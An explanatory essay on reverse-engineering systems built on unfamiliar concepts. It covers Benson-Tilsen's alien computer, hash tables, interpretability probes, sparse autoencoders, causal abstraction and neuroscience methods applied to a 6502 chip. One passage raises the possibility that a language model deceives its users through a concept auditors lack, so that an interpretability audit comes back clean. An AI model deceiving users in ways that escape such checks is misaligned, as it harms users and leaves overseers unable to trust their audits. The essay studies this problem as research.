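# How to reverse-engineer a system when you lack the concepts it runs on

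## The problem: a working computer whose ideas nobody has

Reverse engineering means finding out how a system works by examining it, without its designer's plans. Engineers do it to rival products, and security analysts do it to malicious software. The investigator and the designer usually share many concepts. An analyst who takes apart an unfamiliar program already knows about loops, lists, passwords and files, and has to find out which of them the program uses and where. The task is harder when the system runs on a concept that the investigator lacks, and that perhaps no human has.

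A concept here means an idea that picks out something reusable in how a system works, whether or not any language has a word for it. An investigator's vocabulary is the set of concepts they can use to form hypotheses. An investigator with a complete record of what a system did may still be unable to explain it, because their vocabulary lacks the concept that would make sense of the record. This problem arises in analyzing computer memory, studying minds, and researching AI systems, whose developers can read every number inside them but often cannot tell what the numbers are for.

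### The alien computer

In 2024 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes on AI alignment and the theory of minds, described the problem in a thought experiment. An explorer in the ruins of an alien civilisation finds a machine that still runs. It is recognisably a computer, with wires and banks of capacitors that charge and discharge from moment to moment. The banks appear to be its working memory (RAM). The explorer can read them, and the patterns are intricate and clearly ordered. But the explorer cannot use the machine as its makers did, through a screen or a keyboard, and has no second alien computer to compare it with. Its program relies on a data structure (a way of arranging information in memory so that a program can find and change it) that no human knows. A person could understand this structure, but nobody understands it or anything much like it. The problem is how the explorer should learn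 what the machine is doing.

Proposals for this problem are hard to judge because nobody knows the answer they should lead to, so Benson-Tilsen adds a parallel case where the answer is known. A friend, Green, sits in front of an ordinary computer running a program that uses a hash table, a structure programmers have used since the 1950s. Green has never heard of hash tables or anything usefully similar, and can see only the computer's memory. Anyone who knows what a hash table is can estimate whether a piece of advice would lead Green to the concept.

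The puzzle is hard because any advice to Green must also be usable by the explorer. This rules out explaining hash tables to Green or sending Green to a colleague who studied computer science, because nobody can explain the alien structure to the explorer. Telling Green to try harder or work longer hours is allowed, but would achieve almost nothing. Useful advice has to be specific enough to turn the search in a better direction, and general enough that a person can follow it without knowing what they will find.

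The scientific method, as people usually describe it, offers much more help with checking a hypothesis than with coming up with one, which is where Green is stuck. Green and the explorer can both take the obvious approach of looking for regularities, proposing explanations and testing them. But Benson-Tilsen expects slow progress from hunting for patterns in the readings, and would rather have Green program computers for some demanding purpose.

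### What Green would have to discover

A hash table lets a program find one item among many without looking through them all. Suppose a shop's program stores product names under product numbers, such as 5 for nails, 12 for hinges and 20 for paint. With a hash table, the program uses the product number, called the key, to calculate where the name should be. If it searched a plain list from the top instead, finding one name among a million could take up to a million comparisons.

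For this the program needs a row of numbered places, called buckets, and a fixed rule, called the hash function, that turns any key into a bucket number. Suppose there are eight buckets, numbered 0 to 7, and the rule is "key mod 8", the remainder when the key is divided by 8. Key 12 leaves 4, so the hinges go into bucket 4. Key 20 also leaves 4, so the paint goes into the same bucket. A common way to handle such a collision is to keep a short list in each bucket and store each entry with its key. To look up article 20, the program computes 4, goes directly to bucket 4, and compares 20 with the first key, 12, and then with the second, 20, which matches. The average stays at about two comparisons even with a million articles, if the program adds buckets as the table fills up.

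If the rule changes to "key mod 7", with seven buckets, keys 12 and 5 share a bucket because both leave a remainder of 5, and 20 is alone in bucket 6.

| Key | Bucket under key mod 8 | Bucket under key mod 7 | Bucket under key mod 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 20 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The shop's stock is the same in every column, but the traces in memory differ. The last column matters because programs commonly enlarge a table when it gets crowded, for instance from eight buckets to sixteen, and then place every item again. Under "key mod 16" the three articles no longer collide. Green could see hinges and paint stored together all morning and then, after a burst of copying, find them apart.

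The computer may also put the row of buckets in a different place in memory each time the program starts. If every bucket takes up 16 bytes, bucket 4 begins at address 4160 when the row begins at 4096, and at 9280 when the row begins at 9216. Some programming languages also add randomness on purpose. According to Real Python's reference page *hash()*, Python mixes a random seed into the hash of any piece of text, for security reasons. The same word therefore keeps one hash value throughout a session and gets another in the next, while the hashes of numbers don't change. *PEP 456*, a Python design document, includes a routine of this type. It starts from a secret random number, works through the text one character at a time, multiplying the running value by 1,000,003 and mixing in the next character, and finishes by mixing in the length of the text and a second secret number. If Green records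 two sessions in which a program stores the same words, the words will have different hash values and will usually collide with different words.

The same scheme persists through all these changes, though no single memory cell shows it. The computer calculates a place from the key, stores the key there with the item, and has some way of handling two keys that land in the same place.

Green has the same readings as an expert but doesn't know there is anything like a hash table to look for. A programmer who suspected one would look for signs such as entries that share a bucket, or an occasional move of all the entries into a row twice as long. In favourable cases, an expert might even work out the hash function. None of this knowledge is secret, and the remainders involved are school arithmetic.

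### Missing data, missing answers and missing concepts

Two milder forms of ignorance help clarify Green's position. The first is missing data. If Green's instrument picks up only a shifting, noisy sample of the memory, Green may never see bucket 4 when something happens in it. A better instrument would fix this.

Suppose instead that the readings are perfect and that Green knows about hash tables but not how many buckets this one has. Green now has a question to ask, and readings for four keys can be enough to answer it. If the rule takes a remainder, two keys share a bucket exactly when the number of buckets divides the difference between them. Keys 12 and 20 share one, so the number divides 8 and must be 1, 2, 4 or 8. Keys 5 and 12 are in different buckets, which rules out 1. If Green then finds that keys 12 and 16 are also in different buckets, the number does not divide 4, so it must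 be 8.

That last line of reasoning cannot begin when the concept it needs is missing. Green has every reading but cannot ask how many buckets there are without the idea of a bucket. Green can ask which cells change together, or how often a given cell changes in an hour, and these questions have correct answers. But collecting such answers for years could lengthen the record without supplying the missing idea. More careful testing does not help either if the right hypothesis is never tested.

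The border between lacking an answer and lacking a concept is not perfectly sharp, because some concepts are combinations of familiar ideas. A hash table combines remainders, rows of cells and lists, and Green may well know about all three. A blind search through combinations of familiar ideas would eventually find it, but for practical purposes a combination that nobody would think to try is a concept that nobody has. There are more than two million ways to choose five ideas from a stock of just fifty, without counting the ways to fit those five together, and a working programmer knows far more than fifty.

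*Alien Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in whole research communities. It defines the cognitive availability of a research direction as the likelihood that a typical member of the field would naturally propose it. The paper's immediate concern is with large language models, the AI systems that produce text. Artiles and colleagues think these models recombine familiar material well but often fail to produce ideas that are both coherent and non-obvious to the current community. Their method samples unlikely combinations of existing pieces, which they call idea atoms, whereas Green may lack a piece entirely. Still, in both situations a sound idea can go unproposed because of people's habits of thought, even when there is plenty of evidence.

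### Predicting a calculator without knowing about addition

Green could predict every change in memory and still not understand the program.

Benson-Tilsen's counterexample is a pocket calculator. Imagine someone who has never met the idea of addition but is superb at physics. This person maps every wire and transistor in the calculator, measures the voltages, and builds a simulation of the whole object. Press 7, plus, 5 and equals on the simulated keys, and the simulation yields the right voltages in the display, segment by segment, in the shape of a 1 and a 2. It does so for every sequence of keys. Nothing in the project required its builder to notice that the symbols stand for quantities, or that the final quantity is the sum of the other two. (There is a wrinkle, which Benson-Tilsen concedes: whoever writes a simulator will need addition to write it. But one can use addition as a tool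 all day long and not notice that it is also what the calculator does.)

Suppose the calculator takes numbers of up to eight digits. Each of the two numbers then has 10^8 possible values, including zero, which makes 10^16 possible pairs. The simulation gets all of them right by working through the electronics every time. Leaving aside sums too long for the display, a person who knows addition also gets them right, using a short rule. The same rule works for an abacus or a calculator with entirely different circuits, where the simulation is of no use.

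The difference also shows when something breaks. If a damaged chip makes the calculator display 13 for 7 plus 5, a faithful simulation of that chip will correctly predict 13. Only someone who has the concept of addition can see that 13 is a mistake.

Prediction is still useful. The simulation would help find out which transistor failed, and a proposed explanation that predicted nothing would deserve little trust. But predictive success alone doesn't show that anyone has acquired the concept. Green could train a program to forecast the next state of the memory from the present one, and even if the forecasts were perfect, Green would be unable to explain either the computer or the program.

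### Why neural networks raise the problem

Researchers who study neural networks are close to that position already. A neural network, the type of program behind current AI systems, computes by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. In one common design, each unit, or neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. With inputs of 3 and 4 and weights of 2 and −1, it passes on 2. Large networks have many layers of these units, each layer working on the results of earlier ones. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights, adjusting them in small steps until the network does well on examples or on a task. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), observes that developers thus specify how a model learns, not what it learns.

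A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They correspond to the readings from Green's memory. A researcher who runs the network on their own computer is far better placed than Green, because they can choose the input, record every activation, overwrite any of them, and see how the output changes. People who can only send messages to a commercial model usually don't have this access. For researchers who do, missing data is seldom the obstacle.

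Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computation. Much of the work is looking for features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents. Individual neurons often respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things, so researchers often model a feature as a direction among the activations, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons. In a toy case with two neurons, if the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the activations are 3 and 4, the strength of the feature is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Real models have thousands of neurons. Some directions match familiar concepts. For example, researchers have found one that they can use to push a model towards or away from refusing a request, although Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction may not be the only or the complete way the model represents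 refusal.

The examples that researchers report tend to be of this recognisable sort, and the field's definitions help explain why. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the aim as reverse engineering what networks have learned into "human-understandable algorithms and concepts". It is reasonable to want explanations that people can follow. But if "human-understandable" comes to mean "in terms that humans already have", the definition excludes problems like Green's, since Green could understand a hash table but doesn't have the concept yet.

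Barez and colleagues define a concept more broadly, as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, and they state that it need not have a natural human description. Yet they define a feature in terms of concepts that humans can interpret, which fits their description of the field's methods as largely human-centred. They note that most research concentrates on concepts that people readily understand, and that finding and describing the concepts that matter to a model's computation but fit no human category "remains underexplored".

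The effect of this neglect is hard to tell. Any translation of a network's workings into a simpler causal story that people can follow leaves something out, and Barez and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much, or how far the omitted part would change the explanation. Measuring the loss would require understanding the computation that the story was meant to explain. This is a practical worry for safety, because an auditor checking whether a model deceives its users will look for deception as people conceive of it. If the model gets to the same result through a concept the auditor lacks, a clean report is only weak evidence that the model isn't deceiving its users.

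A language model is easier to study than the alien computer in some respects. Anyone can use a language model by typing to it, whereas the thought experiment rules out ordinary use of the computer. Language models also learn from text that humans wrote, so humans probably already have a good share of their concepts, though how large a share is unknown.

Dmitry Vaintrob raises a more basic objection in the essay *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*. He accepts the thought experiment as a good, if incomplete, account of why it may be hard to take apart a model's thinking well enough to notice deception, but agrees with only about half of it. He replies that humanity has already reverse-engineered an extremely alien computer, which is physics. Waves, particles, space and time all turned out to be unlike what anyone had imagined, and physicists arrived at the new concepts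 mostly by patching old models, gathering data and investigating whatever didn't fit.

Vaintrob's main example is quantum mechanics. In 1900 Max Planck proposed that energy comes in discrete levels. For the next twenty-five years physicists worked with makeshift rules about which orbits an electron may occupy. Everyone admitted the rules made no sense, but they agreed with experiment tolerably well. Then Werner Heisenberg took a table of numbers from this theory, treated it as a matrix (a mathematical object with its own rules of multiplication), and found that it gave a single explanation for many of the scattered results. Vaintrob calls his account somewhat cartoonish, but the history is still good evidence that people can start with the wrong vocabulary and work their way to the right one, and that half-right ideas help along the way. It is weaker evidence that they can do so quickly enough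 for AI, since twenty-five years is a long time to wait for the concepts that would explain a system already in use.

Commenters on the essay questioned whether the success would carry over. One argued that physics is unusually easy because physicists can get practically unlimited data and readily check whether a theory is right. Someone replied that machine learning has even more of both advantages, but granted that the goals of interpretability are messier and less suited to elegant mathematics. Another commenter attributed the success of physics to compositionality, which means that someone who understands the parts of a system can work out how the whole behaves. Biology often lacks this property. For example, scientists understand single nerve cells well but groups of them poorly. If artificial networks are similar, a researcher could explain every unit in a model and still have no concept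 for what a thousand of them do together.

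## Checking whether the concepts you already have fit

The first step with an unfamiliar system is to try the concepts you already have, which takes little effort and often works. Green, for instance, should check the computer's memory for lists and counters before looking for anything stranger. Judging whether a concept fits is harder, because a familiar one can fit badly and still look fine, and a flexible enough method of comparison can make almost any concept appear to fit.

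### What a probe can show

For neural networks, the standard tool is a probe, a small model that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from activations. Suppose the property is whether a word begins with b. The researcher collects a few thousand words, labels each yes or no, runs the network on them, and records the activations at one layer. They set aside perhaps a fifth of the words and fit the probe to the rest.

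The simplest kind of probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, as a neuron does with its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs yes if the total is above zero. With weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1, activations of 3 and 4 give 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, so the output is yes, while activations of 1 and 2 give 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, so the output is no. Training sets the probe's weights without changing the network. The probe's accuracy is the share of the words set aside that it classifies correctly.

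A researcher can cover the whole alphabet by training one probe per letter and picking the letter with the highest score. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this with Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and got the first letter right in 95.8% of test cases. So weighted sums of the activations at that layer are nearly always enough to tell which letter a word begins with.

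A network may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to read many properties from activations, such as syntactic categories and sentence length. Barez and colleagues warn that the field still has to think carefully about what it can conclude from the presence of information. A large probe can also score well by memorising which label goes with which word, if the same words appear in the training and test sentences. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed giving every word a random label and training the same probe to predict those labels. If it does almost as well, its accuracy on the real property is poor evidence about the network.

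Even a perfect and very simple probe can read something that the network never uses. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are". The neuron is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original on every input. A probe could still read gender from the new neuron without ever making a mistake.

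Before saying that a system uses a property, a researcher has to intervene, which means changing part of the system to see what else changes. One good way is to replace a value inside the system with the value it takes on another input. Suppose a researcher thinks that a network adding two-digit numbers works out whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. The researcher runs the network on both sums, then runs the first one again with the supposed carry replaced by its value from the second. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer 81.

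*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. A probe gives evidence about only the first condition. The transplant gives evidence about the second and also shows what the third means, since a network that answers 81 has the wrong carry for the sum it was given.

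### A concept that almost fits

Zhang and colleagues asked whether a simple human concept, the first letter of a word, matches the units of sparse autoencoders. These models rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Each direction is a unit that is active on only some inputs, so one can compare those inputs with the ones that fit the concept.

They used 168,964 tokens (the words and fragments of words that a language model reads) and 36 autoencoders for the same layer of Gemma. For each of the 936 pairs of autoencoder and letter (36 × 26), they looked for units active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter, and took the one active on the fewest tokens overall. They counted the pair as a match if at least 70% of the tokens that unit was active on began with the letter.

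Only 5% of the pairs passed this lenient test, and no unit in any of the autoencoders matched a letter exactly. In 55% of the pairs, the unit was active on almost all of the letter's tokens, typically 97%, but it was active on 2.7 times as many tokens as begin with the letter. If 1,000 tokens begin with the letter, such a unit is active on about 2,700, of which only 970 begin with it. In most of the remaining pairs, either the unit also covered a second letter or the autoencoder had no suitable unit. When Zhang and colleagues instead chose the unit with the best overall match, the share of matches was still 5%.

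Each letter's unit was also active on 25–90% of the tokens with that letter in second place, but on only 3–27% of those with the letter in neither first nor second place. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the units stand for something like "the letter near the start". This description is better but still not good. Two of their own examples of surplus tokens for b are *getBean* and *listBox*, where the b comes fourth and fifth. In both, the b begins the second word of a compound, which is different from being near the start of the token.

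The units also group the tokens differently from the alphabet. Every token that begins with *tw* also begins with *t*, but the unit for *tw* tends to lie inside the unit for *w* instead of the unit for *t*. The units preserved the nesting in only 0.8% of the 58,104 cases in which one human concept lies inside another.

Testing only selected examples would have hidden much of this. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write a short rule to distinguish some tokens that activate a unit from some that don't. One rule for b had an F1 score of 0.93 on a sample of fresh tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. F1 combines the share of accepted tokens that are correct with the share of correct tokens that the rule accepts, and a perfect rule scores 1.

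The sample inflates the rule's score because it contains a fixed number of tokens from each group, whereas tokens outside the unit far outnumber those inside it in the full vocabulary. Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 tokens out of 100,000, and a rule accepts 95% of these and 5% of the others. In a sample of 100 tokens from each group, the rule accepts 95 correct tokens and 5 wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.95. In the whole vocabulary, it accepts 950 correct tokens and 4,950 wrong ones, for an F1 of about 0.28. Such a sample inflates the scores of broad rules the most. For the units that were too large, Zhang and colleagues compared five descriptions, including "starts with the letter", "contains the letter" and the rule written by the language model. All five scored between 0.55 and 0.65 on the whole vocabulary.

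These results come from one task and one layer of one model, and they describe the autoencoders' units, which may not be the units the model computes with. The probe easily reads the first letter from the same activations, so the letter is a reasonable concept for the model even though it fits the units poorly. A researcher who checked the units only against first letters might dismiss one as a muddle of unrelated tokens. Zhang and colleagues point out that whether a unit looks muddled depends on the human vocabulary it is compared with.

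### A mapping that fits anything

The opposite error is to find a fit everywhere. Under an early theory of computation, a physical system runs a program if some mapping pairs the system's states with the program's states in the right order. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 objected that this condition is far too easy to satisfy.

As a rock warms in the sun, it passes through four different states. If we label the first and third states "on" and the second and fourth "off", the rock has run a program that goes on, off, on, off. We could choose labels that make it run any other four-step program, so we learn nothing about the rock by saying it runs this one.

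David Chalmers answered that the program's state must break down into components, with a part of the system for each, and that those parts must affect one another as the program requires. The labels on the rock fail this test because they only describe what happened once. They don't identify a part of the rock that someone could change to make it do what the program would have done.

Research on neural networks applies a similar standard, called causal abstraction. A network implements an algorithm if changing a part of the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. The parts are rarely single neurons, so researchers first use an alignment map, a reversible function that expresses the activations in new coordinates. They change one coordinate, convert back to activations, and run the rest of the network. For example, Geiger and colleagues discuss a small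 network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether the relation within the first pair, "same" or "different", matches the relation within the second. No group of neurons corresponded to the comparison within a pair, but rotating the coordinates was enough to reveal it.

Rotations are simple maps, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without a limit on the map, the old problem returns even with interventions. Under fairly weak assumptions, one can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that, for any desired output, some setting of the layer's activations will produce it. The map can therefore compute the algorithm's intermediate value from the activations, even if the network never does. When a researcher changes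 that value, the map can convert it back into activations that produce the required answer.

The experiments went further than the proof, since some of the networks could not do the task. In one task the model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm first notes the order in which the names appear. With a complex non-linear map, Sutter and colleagues aligned this algorithm perfectly with language models whose weights were still random. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only around step 3,000 of its training, but the map fitted almost perfectly from the start. (Not everything fitted in practice. On the pairs task, one of three algorithms stayed near 50% with every map, apparently because even the most complex map was too small.)

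Allowing only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the coordinates but not bend them, would avoid the proof but miss any property that a network stores in a more complicated way. Small networks sometimes store properties this way, although as of 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model. They judge what a network implements relative to the class of maps allowed, and argue that the way forward is to look at generalisation and prediction. One of the 2025 experiments supports them, since its non-linear map failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. Such tests can often catch a map that has only memorised its training examples, though success on new names would not prove that the map is faithful.

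Linear maps can mislead too, as the model with the useless gender neuron shows. Suppose that a second direction in that model controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are", and that its value is −1 because the subject is singular. We can replace the gender and verb values with two other coordinates, gender and verb minus gender. For "the man" these are −1 and −1 − (−1) = 0. If we transplant the gender value from "the woman", +1, and leave the difference at 0, converting back gives a verb value of 0 + 1 = 1, and the model says "are". The subject's gender then seems to control whether the verb is plural, but only the choice of coordinates links them.

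In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and their colleagues report the same effect in real models. They trained a linear map on a language model so that swapping a subject's gender changed the verb's number, a rule English doesn't have. A more worrying case was the carried one in addition, which earlier researchers had proposed as a plausible step in Llama-3.1-8B. A rotation could not find it, but a slightly more flexible linear map could, and transplanting what the map found changed the model's answers as predicted. But when they deleted the two directions the map relied on, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use these directions to add.

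### Variables without names

Sometimes an investigator finds variables that work but can't say what they are. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, looked for the variables that govern a physical system using only video of it. One frame of their pendulum video contains 128 × 128 pixels in three colours, or 49,152 numbers. Physicists need only two numbers to describe the pendulum's state, the arm's angle and how fast it is turning, and the second cannot be read from a single frame.

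In the first stage of their method, a neural network learns to predict the next frames from the present ones, passing everything through a layer much smaller than the picture. The researchers then estimate how many independent variables that layer contains by counting neighbouring points. If the recorded points lie along a line, doubling the distance from a point roughly doubles the number of neighbours within that distance. On a surface the number grows roughly fourfold, and with four independent variables it grows roughly sixteenfold. In the second stage, another network compresses the layer to that many numbers. Shrinking the first network's layer to this size instead made its predictions fail.

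The estimates were accurate for all the systems whose number of variables was already known. One was a double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from the end of another. Its motion can be chaotic, but four variables describe it fully, usually the two angles and their rates of change. Chen and colleagues also filmed systems whose number of variables was not known, including a lava lamp and a flame.

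The method does not name the individual numbers it finds, which Chen and colleagues collectively call "Neural State Variables". These variables may not match any textbook quantity, because many different sets of variables can describe the same system completely. For example, if a pendulum's angle is 0.3 and its speed is 0.5, one can record their sum, 0.8, and their difference, −0.2, and calculate the angle and speed from those. The sum and difference predict the motion just as well, but neither has a name in physics, and a neural network can learn much more complicated combinations.

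With a pendulum, a researcher can compare the result with known physics. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) reports that the dynamics it learned from videos of springs, pendulums and flowing fluid align closely with classical mechanics. For the flame, nobody knows the right variables to compare with. An investigator who knows how many variables a system needs, and can use them to predict its behavior, still has to find out whether they are familiar quantities in another form or something new.

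### Signs that a concept is missing

A poor fit can have duller causes than a missing concept, such as noisy recordings, wrong labels or a search in the wrong layer. It can also mean that the system makes mistakes. If a network compares pairs correctly except for one input, a researcher can either keep the short rule and call the exception an error, or amend the rule so that it covers the exception. The amended rule is more accurate. But someone who amends the rule every time can never say that the network got anything wrong, just as the simulation of the damaged calculator could not show that 13 was a mistake. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the short rule may explain more if the larger system treats the exception as an error, or if short rules generally predict better. A single exception is therefore weak evidence of a missing concept. These signs are stronger:

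- The exceptions persist when the data get better, and they resemble one another. Errors from noise should be scattered, whereas many of the surplus tokens in the letter units had the letter in second place.
- The familiar concept leaves a large remainder. One has to look in both directions to see it, because a unit that covers 97% of a letter sounds like a match until one asks what else it covers.
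- The definition keeps needing amendments. Green might note that the program stores hinges and paint together, then add "except after a burst of copying", and then "unless the program has restarted since". Each clause repairs the last failure and predicts nothing about the next.
- The score drops sharply when the test moves from chosen examples to all the data, or to names and cases that played no part in the fitting.
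- Only a very flexible mapping makes the concept fit, or the same mapping fits an untrained network equally well.
- A probe reads the property easily, but changing or deleting it hardly affects what the system does. The system may be getting its results by a route for which the investigator has no word.
- A few variables predict the system well, and none of them, alone or in a simple combination, follows any quantity the investigator can name.

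## Pattern finding on machines whose workings are known

When familiar concepts fit badly, researchers can turn to data-first search, which means looking for concepts by finding patterns that help predict the recorded data. Green would guess at regularities in the computer's memory, keep the guesses that made the next reading easier to predict, and build on those. Benson-Tilsen expects this to be a slow way to reach a concept that nobody has. That expectation is hard to test on a brain or a language model, because nobody has the finished explanation to compare the results with. But researchers have also tried pattern finding on a computer chip and on the memory of ordinary programs, where the right answers are in textbooks or source code.

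### Why the data might be a bad place to start

Benson-Tilsen grants that data-first search would eventually succeed, but objects that it is slow. Someone who studied football and insisted on ever more accurate predictions would one day need quantum mechanics, but only as a side effect, and there are much quicker ways to learn it.

Part of the trouble is that a hash table appears in memory only in garbled form, with addresses, hash values and collisions that can change from run to run. Benson-Tilsen contrasts this with Michael Faraday's work on electricity and magnetism in the nineteenth century. Faraday could move a magnet or change a current and map the forces in each arrangement. He was working directly with the things that the later equations describe, whereas Green's memory cells are only indirectly related to keys and buckets.

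The search also throws away useful ideas. Suppose the memory has a million cells and about a hundred of them change at each step. The forecast "nothing will change" is already right about 99.99% of the cells. Green notices that the neighbours of a recently changed cell are more likely to change, and keeps this idea because it raises the score a little. Green then considers whether the place of an item depends on the item itself. That is the central idea of a hash table, but it predicts nothing until Green also knows which cells hold the keys and what rule turns a key into a place. If Green keeps only ideas that quickly improve prediction, it will drop this one and go back to neighbouring cells. Benson-Tilsen thinks the demand for quick gains does steer the search by something relevant to the goal, but makes it reach the better ideas later.

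Data that are good for confirming a theory may be poor at suggesting it. General relativity explains an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, and anyone who has the theory can use the orbit to convince others. But studying Mercury's orbit may not be a good way to come up with general relativity.

A commenter on the thought experiment objected that hash functions are built to be as hard as possible to invert, so Green's problem may be too hard for any existing science. Benson-Tilsen replied that collisions and resizing still leave visible patterns for someone who knows what to look for, and that the same puzzle could use an algorithm that isn't designed to hide anything. The reply seems right, since Green doesn't have to recover keys from hash values, but the patterns help only an investigator who already has the concept.

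Another commenter defended the slow accumulation of patterns. Naturalists before Charles Darwin lacked the theory of evolution, but they had concepts such as species and life cycle, which condensed many observations into fewer things to explain. Without these concepts, Darwin would have had a much harder time. Benson-Tilsen thought such work was far too slow for understanding minds, without calling it useless. A method might belong in a plan to solve the problem in 300 years but not in a plan to solve it in 30. So it matters whether pattern finding can produce intermediate concepts like "species", even when it doesn't produce the final theory.

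### Neuroscience methods on a games console chip

In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. In Brown's retelling (*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, 2014), an engineer would trace the components and draw a circuit diagram, while a biologist would get a hundred radios, snip a transistor out of each, and check whether they made a peculiar buzzing noise.

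In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) did something similar with a simulation of a real processor, the MOS 6502, in place of Benson-Tilsen's simulated calculator. The 6502 was the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and is almost identical to the one in the Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had already removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and it runs the original games.

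Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so the recordings cover only the games starting up.

Any student of computer engineering knows what a good explanation of the chip looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, and goes on to the next. An instruction might be to add two numbers held in registers, small stores inside the chip. The circuit that adds them is made of one-bit adders, each adder is made of a few logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording tested whether standard methods from neuroscience would lead towards this description.

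Jonas and Kording first used an algorithm to sort the transistors around three registers into types by their connections. One type contained the transistors that hold a digital state from one tick of the clock to the next, and another contained those that control the flow of data between the registers and a shared set of wires. These types correspond to real functions, so they are perhaps the closest thing in the study to the naturalists' species. But the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, and the types reflect a mixture of local and global circuitry. They found the result "superficially impressive" but still far from an account of how the processor works.

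Next, Jonas and Kording tested the effects of damage by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference, and for 1,560 all three games failed. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) Those 186 transistors belong to circuits for simple operations, such as adding, that any program can use, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a Donkey Kong transistor. Presumably the opening instructions of one game needed a circuit that the others did not. Jonas and Kording expect that these results would not carry over to other games.

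Interventions are usually better evidence than probes, but they can mislead when the behaviour being measured is badly chosen. Each of Jonas and Kording's interventions on the chip was clean, and the effects were real. But they measured whether the chip could draw the first picture of *Donkey Kong*, which involves thousands of different operations and corresponds to no part of the machine.

Neuroscientists often describe a nerve cell by the stimulus that makes it fire most. Jonas and Kording tried to describe transistors the same way. They counted how often each transistor had switched on in the last 100 time steps and compared the count with the brightness of the pixel just displayed. A small number of transistors responded strongly to particular brightnesses, but none of the five that the study illustrates has anything directly to do with brightness. They probably showed this pattern because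 different stages of the game display different colours and use different circuits.

They also looked at 64 transistors together during the first tenth of a second of *Space Invaders*. Most pairs showed almost no correlation, but a model that assumed the transistors were independent failed badly for larger groups. This can happen in a very simple circuit. Take two transistors that are each on half the time, at random and independently, and a third that is on when exactly one of the other two is on. Any two of the three look unrelated, but all three are never on together, which would happen one time in eight if they were independent. Circuits that add binary digits contain relations of this type. Earlier researchers had also found weak correlations in pairs and strong ones in groups of nerve cells, and hoped to learn from them how the cells interact. On the chip, the same pattern came from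 a simple kind of interaction, which the statistics did not reveal.

Averaging the activity over regions of the chip produced traces that looked rather like brain recordings, with a characteristic rhythm in each region. Some neuroscientists take the way such activity spreads over slow and fast frequencies as a sign that the brain organises itself near a critical point, like a pile of sand about to slide. The chip showed a similar spread, although its designers did not build it to work near a critical point and its rhythms are by-products of the computation.

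Jonas and Kording then used these regional averages to find which parts of the chip influence which. Their method, Granger causality, compares two forecasts of a region's activity. One uses only that region's own past, and the other also uses the past of a second region. If the second forecast is better, the method draws an arrow from the second region to the first. The search is purely data-first, since a gain in prediction is the only test. Some arrows were correct, including those from the circuits that decode instructions to the status bits, which record facts about recent results, and from the registers to the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But for *Donkey Kong* the method also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers.

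The last analysis used all the transistors at once. It described each transistor's activity over 100,000 time steps as a weighted sum of the same six signals, with no negative weights. Jonas and Kording chose the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. They compared the six signals with 25 others whose purpose they knew. Two of the six followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading memory and writing to it.

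These matches are correct, and a neuroscientist who found their equivalent in a brain would probably be pleased. But Jonas and Kording could name the signals only because they had the list of 25. Knowing that a chip has a clock also explains little about what it computes. In the preprint of the same title, Jonas and Kording (2016) added that cruder recordings would probably have revealed these signals too, since they affect the whole chip.

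### What would have helped with the chip

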